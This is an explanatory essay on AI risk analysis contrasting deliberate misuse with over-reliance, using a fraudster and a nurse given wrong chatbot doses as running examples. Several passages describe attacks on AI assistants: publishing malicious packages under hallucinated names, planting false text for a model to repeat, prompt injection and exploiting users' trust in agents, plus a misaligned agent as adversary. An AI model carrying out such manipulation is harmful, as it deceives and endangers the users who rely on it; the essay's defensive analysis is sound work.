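# Deliberate misuse and unintended over-reliance in AI risk analysis

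## How AI risk analysis works and the two kinds of harm compared here

AI risk analysis is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm, how likely and serious that harm would be, and what could prevent it. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text in reply to almost any request. People can use these models to cause harm deliberately, as when a fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank, sends it to a few hundred pensioners and empties the accounts of those who reply. People can also cause harm unintentionally by relying on a model's mistakes, as when a nurse asks the same chatbot for the dose of an antibiotic, gets a wrong figure and gives the patient that dose.

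The fraudster's case is misuse, which here means using an AI system with intent to harm. The nurse's case is over-reliance, which roughly means acting on a wrong AI answer. Other writers use "misuse" differently. In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, the American patient-safety organisation ECRI ranks chatbot "misuse" first for 2026, by which it means clinicians and patients trusting a bad answer in good faith. This is the older sense of the word from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, where misuse of automation means relying on it too much.

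In *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a survey of 1,136 practising US nurses, 65.3% had used generative AI for a work task in the past year, though any task counted and an online panel may attract nurses who like technology. Chatbots' answers to hard questions can be badly wrong. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely available chatbots between July and September 2025 on three invented cases of patients with failing kidneys. The recommended antibiotic doses agreed with the medical literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. When one investigator repeated a question to the same chatbot in a fresh session, the daily dose could differ by as much as 1000%. In one answer, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day for a toddler weighing 10 kg, where the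 literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. The answer also misstated the dose per kilogram by a factor of ten, and it included equations that would probably have reassured a hurried reader.

These were difficult cases, on which experts often give a range, and the models are more than a year old. But reports of wrong doses have continued. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence, the best performer in the earlier test, gave a dangerously high dose. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports similar findings by the company Doximity about general-purpose models. Doximity has an interest in the result because it offers its own dose-checking tool.

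### From hazard to control

Safety engineers have an established vocabulary for cases like the nurse's. AI researchers have borrowed it, often loosely. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) complained that they use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably.

Harm is the damage itself. For the nurse's patient, it is poisoning if the dose is too high, or an infection that continues if the dose is too low. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In this case, the hazard is that a wrong dose is about to reach the patient and nothing is in place to stop it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) warns analysts not to confuse a hazard with its causes. It classes "Operator is distracted" as a cause, and by the same rule "the chatbot made an arithmetic error" and "the nurse was in a hurry" are also causes. The distinction matters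 because an analyst who records the chatbot's error as the hazard will look for remedies only in the chatbot.

The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. A developer may include only the model and treat the nurse as outside the system, while a hospital would include the nurse, the pharmacist and the drug charts. Their analyses of the same wrong dose would then list different things to fix.

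Severity is how bad the harm would be. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, graded 1,600 chatbot answers about the medicines of 100 elderly patients on a World Health Organization scale that runs from none through mild, moderate and severe to death. For three of the four chatbots, possible harm rose significantly as kidney function fell. Among the eight patients with severely reduced kidney function, the average rating was "mild" for every chatbot. The answers date from October 2024, and a mild average could include a few grave errors. The pattern still makes sense because healthy kidneys can clear an excess of a drug that failing kidneys cannot, so severity depends on the patient as well as on the size of the mistake.

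Probability is how likely the harm is. For the nurse it breaks down into a chain, in which each term assumes that the previous step has happened:

P(harm) = P(the nurse asks) × P(the answer is wrong) × P(the nurse acts on it) × P(the dose injures the patient)

Hambrick and colleagues measured something close to the second term. Barbonus and colleagues judged what might follow if a physician received the answer as advice. Nobody in either study acted on an answer, so neither study measured the third term, which is what makes a model's error a case of over-reliance.

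Risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Khlaaf treats it as the product of the two, so a rare harm can still be a large risk if enough people are exposed. ECRI cites an OpenAI figure of more than 40 million people a day who use ChatGPT for health information. If one in a million of them came to serious harm as a result, a rate invented here for illustration, that would be more than 40 people a day. Fraud grows in a similar way, because producing the thousandth letter with a model takes no more work than producing the first.

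A control is a measure that makes a hazard less probable or its harm less severe. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers remove the hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce its likelihood or its consequences. A developer could make the chatbot refuse every question about doses, but this would also block the correct answers. A hospital could require the nurse to check each figure against a drug reference, which is close to ECRI's advice to verify chatbot information with a knowledgeable source. Blood tests during treatment would limit the damage by revealing a wrong drug level early, and nearly all the answers that Hambrick and colleagues collected recommended such monitoring. Leveson and Thomas also count regulation, insurance and workplace culture as controls.

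Some danger usually remains after these steps. Engineers call it residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Under the British regulatory test "as low as reasonably practicable", whoever is responsible for the risk may stop reducing it when the sacrifice needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### Starting from an attacker or from a loss

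Much of the disagreement over misuse and over-reliance comes from two working habits. Security analysts usually begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, with what means and for what purpose. For the scam letter, the attacker is a criminal who wants money and has an ordinary account, no technical skill and enough patience to reword a request after a refusal. That description leads quite directly to controls. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests, watch for accounts that produce letters in bulk, and close them.

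The main strength of this approach is that it accounts for the opponent's persistence. Suppose a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts. Ordinary users will rarely notice, but someone who makes three thousand independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. An analyst who looked only at the average failure rate would badly underestimate the risk from the fraudster.

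The same method finds almost nothing in the nurse's case because nobody is attacking. The request is legitimate and the answer contains no forbidden material, so a filter that looks for bad intentions has nothing to catch. The nurse can enter a threat model only as a victim, for instance if someone has tampered with the medical texts the chatbot draws on. This can happen, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese engineering terms, makes the general point that a security event can become a safety accident. But a threat model that covers tampering still leaves out every wrong dose the chatbot produces when nobody has interfered.

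Leveson and Thomas tell a story that shows how a device designed mainly to stop attackers can cause harm in ordinary use. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, as it was designed to. They could not drive off in port, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

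Safety engineers, by contrast, start with losses. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, the people with a stake in a system first name the outcomes they cannot accept, such as death, injury or the leak of sensitive information. The analysts then search systematically for the conditions that would cause those outcomes, whether or not anyone intends harm. This is called hazard analysis. If the loss is "a patient is injured", the analysts would find several possible causes on the nurse's ward. The nurse may not have told the chatbot about the patient's kidney function. There may be no pharmacist on duty at night. The chatbot may present a guess in the same tone as a well-supported figure; Hambrick and colleagues found that only 37% of answers acknowledged any uncertainty. Deliberate tampering is another possible cause.

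Such an analysis can also cover the fraudster, once somebody names "a person loses their savings" as a loss. Khlaaf argues that a threat can count as a type of hazard, so a safety framework can usually include a threat model. She considers threat modelling alone a poor way to find the harms a model causes, because its purpose is to protect a system from the outside world. Her argument is persuasive about what a safety analysis can cover, but weaker as a guarantee that the analysis will be good, because it can list "criminals" as a cause and say very little about how they adapt. Some older engineering methods would make this worse because they rely on measured rates of random failure in hardware parts. Khlaaf herself rejects them for AI because software fails systematically, through its design. They would suit fraud even less, because a fraudster's attempts are less random than software failures.

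The labels "safety" and "security" do not quite match over-reliance and misuse. Khlaaf separates them by the direction of harm, with safety protecting the surroundings from the system and security protecting the system from its surroundings. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* makes the same distinction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead separates them by intention, with unintentional harm under safety and intentional harm under security. The wrong dose is a safety matter on either definition. The scam letter is a security matter under the definition based on intention, but a safety matter under the one based on direction, because nobody attacked the model and the damage fell on outsiders.

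"Threat model" also has a second, looser meaning. Feakins and colleagues observe that researchers working on the most capable AI systems use it for roughly what the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls a hazardous event, an event that can cause harm. A threat model in this sense need not include a human attacker. The stricter sense, which requires an adversary, separates the two habits.

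### Who does the analysis, and why they have to choose

Developers analyse the risks of their own models. For example, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) examines OpenAI's programming model Codex and lists over-reliance among its hazards. Security researchers probe models from outside. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute study how to argue that a model is safe enough to release, and regulators and standards bodies set requirements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for addressing the risks and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable.

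None of these organisations can examine every risk. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier synthesis that collected 1,725 documented risks from 74 frameworks, and such a list is hard to complete for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf compares the problem with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design against set requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She proposes that analysts define the conditions under which an AI system should operate and assess each application separately. That would make the work manageable, but somebody would still have to decide which applications to assess first.

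According to Saeri and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells organisations to triage risks because resources are finite, and the risk management standard ISO 31000 advises putting effort where the expected harm is greatest. But expected harm depends partly on how likely a failure is, and Khlaaf calls estimating that probability an open problem for AI, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Without good estimates, analysts rely on judgement, and a team that usually starts by considering attackers will tend to judge the fraudster's case more urgent than the nurse's.

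Anyone who has to divide a limited budget between misuse and over-reliance needs to ask how much attention each gets now, whether the evidence justifies that division, and how a single analysis can cover both kinds of harm.

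## Where intention divides harms and where it does not

To compare how much attention misuse and over-reliance get, we have to sort harms into the two groups, and most people sort them by intention. A fraudster who uses AI to write scam letters to pensioners is misusing it, while a nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose on an AI's advice is over-relying on it, because only the fraudster intended harm. This test works well for clear cases like these, but it is harder to apply when someone foresees a harm and accepts it, or when one person exploits another's trust in an AI system.

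### Accidents, misuse and structure

The prevailing view in 2019 divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division leaves something out. It describes misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice. Examples include faking a video to disrupt an election and automating phishing, which is sending messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. An accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

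The wrong dose fits awkwardly into this scheme. The chatbot's error looks like an accident, and the usual remedies for accidents, such as making systems more robust, would make such errors rarer. But the person who gave the patient the drug meant well and did not build the system, and the scheme has no obvious place for such a person.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the categories of misuse and accident can both overlook harms that a technology causes by changing the choices people face. The categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions and punishment. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions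 about mobilising. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but on one prominent reading they contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war, even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them.

They therefore added a third perspective, which they called structural. It concerns incentives and institutions, and it assumes that the danger would often stay much the same if one person behaved differently. They wrote that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

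They applied this to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Regulation and legal liability might have removed that pressure, unlike better cameras, because they change the incentives for every company at once.

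The same reasoning applies to the nurse. If a ward has no pharmacist at night and too few staff, replacing one hurried nurse with another will change little, and the hospital would do better to change the staffing or the procedure for checking doses.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, explains that structure is a way of looking at a risk, not a third category beside accidents and misuse. An analyst can therefore apply it to any accident or misuse. The Uber crash had structural causes and also involved some incompetence. If a language model spreads because researchers are rewarded for publishing, and propagandists then use it, the harm has structural causes and also involves malice. Whittlestone and her co-author therefore see no sense in asking what proportion of AI risk is structural. An analyst can still ask how much a change in incentives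 would reduce a given risk compared with other measures.

### Known side effects and negligence

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger attacked the two-part division more directly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He wrote about existential risk ("x-risk"), or threats to humanity's survival, but his argument concerns what people know when they take a risk, which also matters for smaller harms.

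Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because much of the harm will fall on others. If that ends badly, he argues, calling it an accident excuses the developers, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. He thinks calling it misuse is also wrong, because it suggests that someone set out to do evil and succeeded. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to it in return for a large personal benefit. In the discussion below the post, he wrote that "A known side-effect is not an accident." He later added that he objected less to the two words than to treating them as a pair that covers every case.

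Several replies defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the word often invites blame when a company deploys a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounds much more as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, noted that the American presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, a commenter, countered that people in road safety are giving up the word because it seems to excuse the driver.

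This part of the disagreement is mostly about connotations, as Byrnes suspected. His stronger reason for keeping some distinction was that newcomers tend to assume any AI catastrophe must be deliberate, and he wanted a way to tell them that an AI system might do something its makers never wanted. But he came to agree that accident and misuse do not cover all the cases. For example, two countries could use AI systems to fight a war that killed everyone, even if each system did what its generals asked and neither side was a villain.

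Another commenter, zeshen, defended the division because it helps people choose remedies. Someone who mistakes a real gun for a stage prop needs a better safety procedure, while school shootings call for laws and security. Krueger accepted that this might be useful in very limited contexts. For misuse and over-reliance, the division seems more useful than he allowed, because refusing malicious requests and checking doses are different tasks. His objection is stronger against the idea that a harm must be either malicious or innocent.

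Seb Farquhar suggested in the same discussion that negligent harms fall between accident and misuse. A commenter on Whittlestone's post offered a finer, five-degree scale from the law. The table applies that scale to invented cases from the two running examples.

| Degree | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the harm, or wants something that requires it | A fraudster uses a chatbot to rob pensioners |
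| Oblique intent | Knows the harm will follow as a side effect | A company sells a dosing chatbot knowing that it will injure some patients |
| Recklessness | Knows there is a chance of harm | A nurse reads a warning about wrong doses and uses the figure unchecked |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance | A nurse forgets training on chatbot errors and never thinks to check |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | A nurse checks the figure against a drug reference that contains the same misprint |

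Only the top row describes malicious use. The reckless nurse and the negligent nurse both over-rely on the chatbot, with different degrees of fault, while the nurse in the last row checked the answer and, by bad luck, found it confirmed. The company in the second row does not want anyone to be hurt and does not itself rely on the chatbot's answers, so it belongs to neither group, but it creates the conditions in which other people over-rely.

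### The AI Risk Repository's three questions

Someone classifying hundreds of risks cannot argue about each one at such length. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts its 1,725 risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system went into use. Each of the three questions also has an "other" option, and the paper calls this scheme a causal taxonomy.

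They adapted it from a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorts dangers by whether they come from people's deliberate actions, people's mistakes, the environment or the AI system itself. The team tried the scheme on a sample of risks, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated the process until the categories no longer needed changing. Of the 1,725 risks, 1,480 (86%) contained enough information to classify.

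Of these risks, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional. The remaining 30% were classed as "other", because the source did not make the intention clear or described a risk that could arise either way. Privacy risks, for example, can arise when a model leaks personal data by mistake or when a thief extracts it deliberately.

The 30% figure describes how people write about risks. The coders followed each source's wording and avoided guessing at motives, so some of the 30% may reflect vague writing. One reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. A real event may also be easier to classify than a general risk, because an investigator can ask what the people involved were trying to do. Annotators for *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news reports, must label every incident intentional or unintentional.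 This produces cleaner totals but doesn't show which incidents were hard to classify.

Slattery and colleagues use "intentional" for an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but an expected outcome need not be a desired one. On a literal reading, the company that knows its dosing chatbot will injure some patients causes an intentional harm, even though it has no malice. This is Krueger's known side effect. The "intentional" 35% therefore cannot be used as a measure of misuse.

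Over-reliance is even harder to find with these questions. Suppose a source describes the nurse's wrong dose. A coder who blames the chatbot will record an unintentional risk from AI after deployment, a combination that accounts for 14% of the risks. A coder who blames the nurse will record an unintentional risk from a human (4%), and one who blames the interaction between them will choose a third combination (2%). All three choices are defensible. The fraudster's case is simpler because it involves an intentional human action after deployment, the most common combination at 18%. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks emerge from people and AI systems together, and that assigning them to one or the other is a simplification.

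They also sort the risks by subject. Over-reliance has its own heading, "Overreliance and unsafe use", but the description under it mentions malicious actors who exploit a user's trust.

### What "misuse" means in different fields

Some of the confusion comes from the word "misuse" itself. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave human-factors research the sense that ECRI still follows. They distinguished four ways in which people deal with automation:

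- Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off.
- Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions.
- Disuse means neglecting it, often because its alarms have gone off too many times for no reason.
- Abuse means that designers and managers automate a task without proper regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

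People can misuse or underuse automation without malice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe misuse as inadvertent. In one of their cases, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse, or under-reliance, is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

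"Abuse" is also misleading to modern readers, who would probably expect it to mean a crime. Parasuraman and Riley used it for decisions by managers and designers, and observed that such decisions can promote both misuse and disuse by operators. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe later called a structural cause.

People who work on AI policy usually mean malice by "misuse". The Repository's subject heading is "Malicious actors & misuse", although one of its examples is a student who hands in a chatbot's essay.

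Product safety adds a third sense, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines this as using a product in a way the supplier did not intend, but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, and a sensible chair maker allows for it. The EU AI Act of 2024 has a similar definition, which compares the use with the system's intended purpose and also covers predictable interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Developers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse when they assess risks.

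Neither definition depends on motive. Predictable carelessness falls under both, and so can predictable fraud. This makes the idea useful to anyone who wants an analysis to cover ordinary users, because a developer cannot dismiss a careless user simply for not following the instructions.

Over-reliance differs from foreseeable misuse because it can occur when a system is used as intended. For example, a nurse might ask a hospital's dose-calculation chatbot for a dose and believe a wrong answer. An analyst would have to find this danger under normal use. If the nurse instead asked a general chatbot whose terms forbid medical use, the same mistake would be foreseeable misuse, even though the nurse behaved the same way. A developer can therefore move a lot of ordinary behaviour from normal use to foreseeable misuse by describing the intended purpose narrowly.

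### Invented package names

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves, and they download packages of ready-made code from public collections where almost anyone can publish. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. Its name is a hallucination, meaning fluent output that a model has made up. Normally the programmer tries to install the package, gets an error message and loses a minute.

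Attackers can make a coding assistant's mistakes more harmful. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common software weaknesses are widely used by security teams. It describes a scenario in which attackers learn which package names assistants often invent, then publish harmful packages under those names. A developer who trusts the assistant installs one of these packages and lets the attacker into the company's systems.

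The best-known measurements come from Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, which used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. When the researchers ran the same prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. This repetition matters because an attacker gains little from a name that appears only once. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current assistants invent packages.

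The attacker means harm and the programmer does not, and the damage requires both of them. It also requires the model's error. In the notation used earlier for the wrong dose:

P(break-in) = P(the assistant invents a name) × P(an attacker has published it) × P(the programmer installs it unchecked)

If any one of these probabilities were zero, the attack would fail, so classifying the event as misuse or over-reliance does little to help prevent it. The attacker's intention does matter for a criminal charge. To prevent such attacks, a company should reduce whichever probability it can lower most cheaply, and it usually has more influence over its own programmers than over a stranger.

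Some controls address only half of the problem. Training a model to refuse malicious requests does not help here, because the programmer's request is innocent and an attacker could learn the common names by asking ordinary programming questions. An automatic check that a package exists would catch the harmless version of the error but miss the attack, because the attacker has published a package under that name. A list of approved packages would stop both. A programmer could also stop both by looking up who published the package and how long it has been there, although someone using an assistant to save time may not want to do this for every suggestion.

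### Planted text and ignored warnings

In another kind of mixed case, someone places false text where an AI assistant will read it, and the assistant repeats it to a user who believes it. OWASP's earlier *LLM09* entry, "Overreliance", describes a news organisation that depends heavily on a language model to write articles. A malicious actor feeds the model misleading information, and the organisation publishes it.

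Here the deception is deliberate, and a security analyst would look for the person responsible, but the reader of the answer is in much the same position as the nurse. A false statement that somebody planted can look identical on the screen to one the model made up, and acting on either does equal damage. Controls near the source, such as restricting what the assistant may read, help more against planted text than against the model's own inventions, while controls near the user can help with both. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations not to let a model's response automatically trigger payments, emails or changes to systems, because a check in between reduces the impact of "wrong or manipulated outputs".

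However, checking can fail when someone has planted the text. The same centre recommends linking to sources so that users can open the original document. If that document is the planted one, a user who follows the link will find the false claim confirmed. The user needs a source that the attacker has not touched, which is a stricter requirement than for catching an ordinary hallucination.

The reckless user raises the opposite problem, because there is no attacker but the user is not entirely innocent. Suppose the chatbot displays a warning that its doses may be wrong. The nurse reads and understands it, but gives the dose anyway because six other patients are waiting. The nurse intends no harm, so this is over-reliance, but a court or an employer might reasonably judge it more harshly than an honest misunderstanding.

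That judgement helps little with prevention. A second warning would probably work no better than the one the nurse already ignored. The hospital could require a colleague to confirm the dose, or have the prescribing software reject doses outside a safe range. These measures work whether the nurse is reckless, negligent or simply misinformed.

The number of people who ignore the warning also matters. If one nurse in a thousand ignores it, the hospital may reasonably treat that as individual conduct. If half of them do, the behaviour is predictable, and it would make more sense to examine the workload and the design of the tool. The intentions that deserve scrutiny may then be those of a manager who knew that nobody had time to check, or of a developer who added the warning mainly to shift responsibility.

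### Over-reliance in OWASP's lists

OWASP has changed how it treats these cases since 2023, when it published its first list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs). "Overreliance" was ninth. In version 1.0 of the entry, *LLM09*, over-reliance occurs when "systems or people depend on LLMs" to make decisions or produce content "without sufficient oversight". Another version of the entry first describes a model that produces wrong information in an authoritative manner, and then the people who trust it.

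Both definitions allow for harm without an attacker, but because the entry is in a security document, its examples appear under the heading "Example Attack Scenarios". Two of them involve no attack. In one, a programming team accepts insecure code from an assistant, and in the other, a model plagiarises by accident.

In the 2025 edition, OWASP replaced the heading "Overreliance" with "Misinformation", which it defined as false or misleading output that appears credible. It called over-reliance "a related issue" that makes the effects of misinformation worse.

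Much of the practical advice survived. In the 2025 entry, OWASP still recommends checking answers against trusted sources, training users, and designing interfaces that show a system's limits. It also recommends training human reviewers so that they do not over-rely on the model themselves. In one scenario, a company offers an inaccurate medical chatbot and loses a lawsuit after patients come to harm, and OWASP states that this required no malicious attacker. The new title could still affect what people measure, because a team responsible for "misinformation" will naturally count wrong answers but may not check how often users believe them, as a team responsible for "over-reliance" would have to.

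Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh in the new edition of the LLM Top 10, published on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security company Invicti, a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for the rest. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, the widest disagreement on the list.

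That result is notable because security specialists might be expected to notice attackers first, but it needs careful interpretation. Databases of software vulnerabilities rarely record a nurse's wrong dose, so they provide little evidence about over-reliance outside software. An incident count can also fall because people defend themselves well. According to Invicti, OWASP used this argument to keep prompt injection (an attacker's text changing a model's behaviour) in first place, although the incident data alone would have dropped it from the top ten.

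The 2026 definition of misinformation is also broader. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it now covers output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or the action of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that invents a serious flaw in a company's code and files an urgent report, leading an engineer to spend three hours looking for the flaw.

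OWASP has a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the ninth entry, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", as someone taking advantage of a user's excessive trust in an agent to manipulate the user or extract sensitive data. Over-reliance thus returns to the headings as a weakness that an adversary can exploit. According to the security company Aikido, the adversary can also be a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

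This entry does not fit well when a user believes an agent's unintentional mistake, since nobody is exploiting anyone. The previous entry, "Cascading Failures", is a closer fit. In one of Aikido's examples, a planning agent hallucinates and issues destructive tasks to several other agents. No one intends harm, and the other agents, rather than a user, rely too heavily on the planning agent's output.

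## What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance here means acting on AI output that is wrong, or delegating to an AI system a task it should not be given. The rough definition used so far, acting on a wrong AI answer, is enough to tell the nurse from the fraudster, but counting cases requires this stricter one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same definition. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting or ignoring correct output, as when the chatbot gives the correct dose and the nurse prefers a wrong one from memory.

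### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on advice they do not trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

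A hurried nurse who read a chatbot's warning and used the dose it gave anyway relied on it without fully trusting it. A colleague may think highly of the chatbot and still look up every dose because the ward requires it. A questionnaire about trust would identify the colleague as the one at risk, although the hurried nurse is the one giving unchecked doses.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the scores explained only about 18% of the variation. A trust survey is therefore a weak substitute for observing what people do, and it cannot show whether the advice they followed was right.

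### Commission and omission

Human-factors researchers divide the mistakes people make with automated aids into two kinds. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes them as errors of commission and errors of omission. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong, for example by giving a wrong dose that the ward's software recommended. They make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, they might give two drugs that interact dangerously because the software, which usually flags such combinations, missed this one.

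Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because no false statement appears on the screen. When an alarm fails to sound, an analyst can treat the silence as the output "nothing is wrong" and count it as an error. This works less well for chatbots, since an answer about a patient can be correct in every line and still leave out the patient's allergy.

People also miss problems when they have no automated aid, so a miss is not in itself evidence of over-reliance. Skitka accounted for this by giving an aid to only some of her 80 students in a simulated flying task. Of six events that the aid failed to report, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid can explain the difference between those averages, but not the misses that would have happened without it.

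### Two rates and a hundred questions

For a task with right and wrong answers, two rates describe how well someone uses AI advice. The vertical bar means "given that":

over-reliance rate = P(accept | AI wrong)

under-reliance rate = P(reject | AI right)

Suppose a user answers 100 two-option questions and sees an AI's answer to each. The AI is right on 80 questions, and the user accepts 76 of those answers. It is wrong on 20, and the user accepts 14 of those. The over-reliance rate is 14/20, or 70%, and the under-reliance rate is 4/80, or 5%. Because there are only two options, the user chooses the right answer each of the six times they reject a wrong one. The final score is 76 + 6 = 82.

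That score looks good because the AI alone would have scored 80. But a very different user could also score 82 by rejecting 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones, which is an over-reliance rate of 10% and an under-reliance rate of 20%. Their identical scores don't show that the first user needs to check more and the second needs to accept more.

The reason is that accuracy weights each rate by how often it applies:

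accuracy = P(AI right) × (1 − under-reliance rate) + P(AI wrong) × (1 − over-reliance rate)

In the first user's case, this is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82. As the AI improves, over-reliance has less effect on the total. If the AI were right on 95 questions and the user's two rates stayed the same, the expected score would be about 92 out of 100. If the user then stopped catching errors altogether, the score would fall by only 1.5 points. That drop hardly matters on a quiz, but it could matter a great deal if the five wrong answers were drug doses.

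The students in Skitka's study showed the same pattern. Those with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But when the aid gave six wrong instructions, they followed an average of 3.92, even though they knew their other instruments were always accurate.

A score for "appropriate reliance", which counts both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, can also hide over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the explanations did not help them catch errors. Researchers still often report accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured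 appropriate reliance. Of these, 16 reported accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance as a separate figure.

### What the user would have answered alone

The 70% rate does not show whether the AI changed the user's mind, because the user might have given some of the 14 wrong answers anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Twenty of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used a procedure of this kind.

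Suppose the user in the example would have scored 70 alone. The 100 questions might then divide as follows:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Questions | Label under the two rates | Label if only disagreements count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
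| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |

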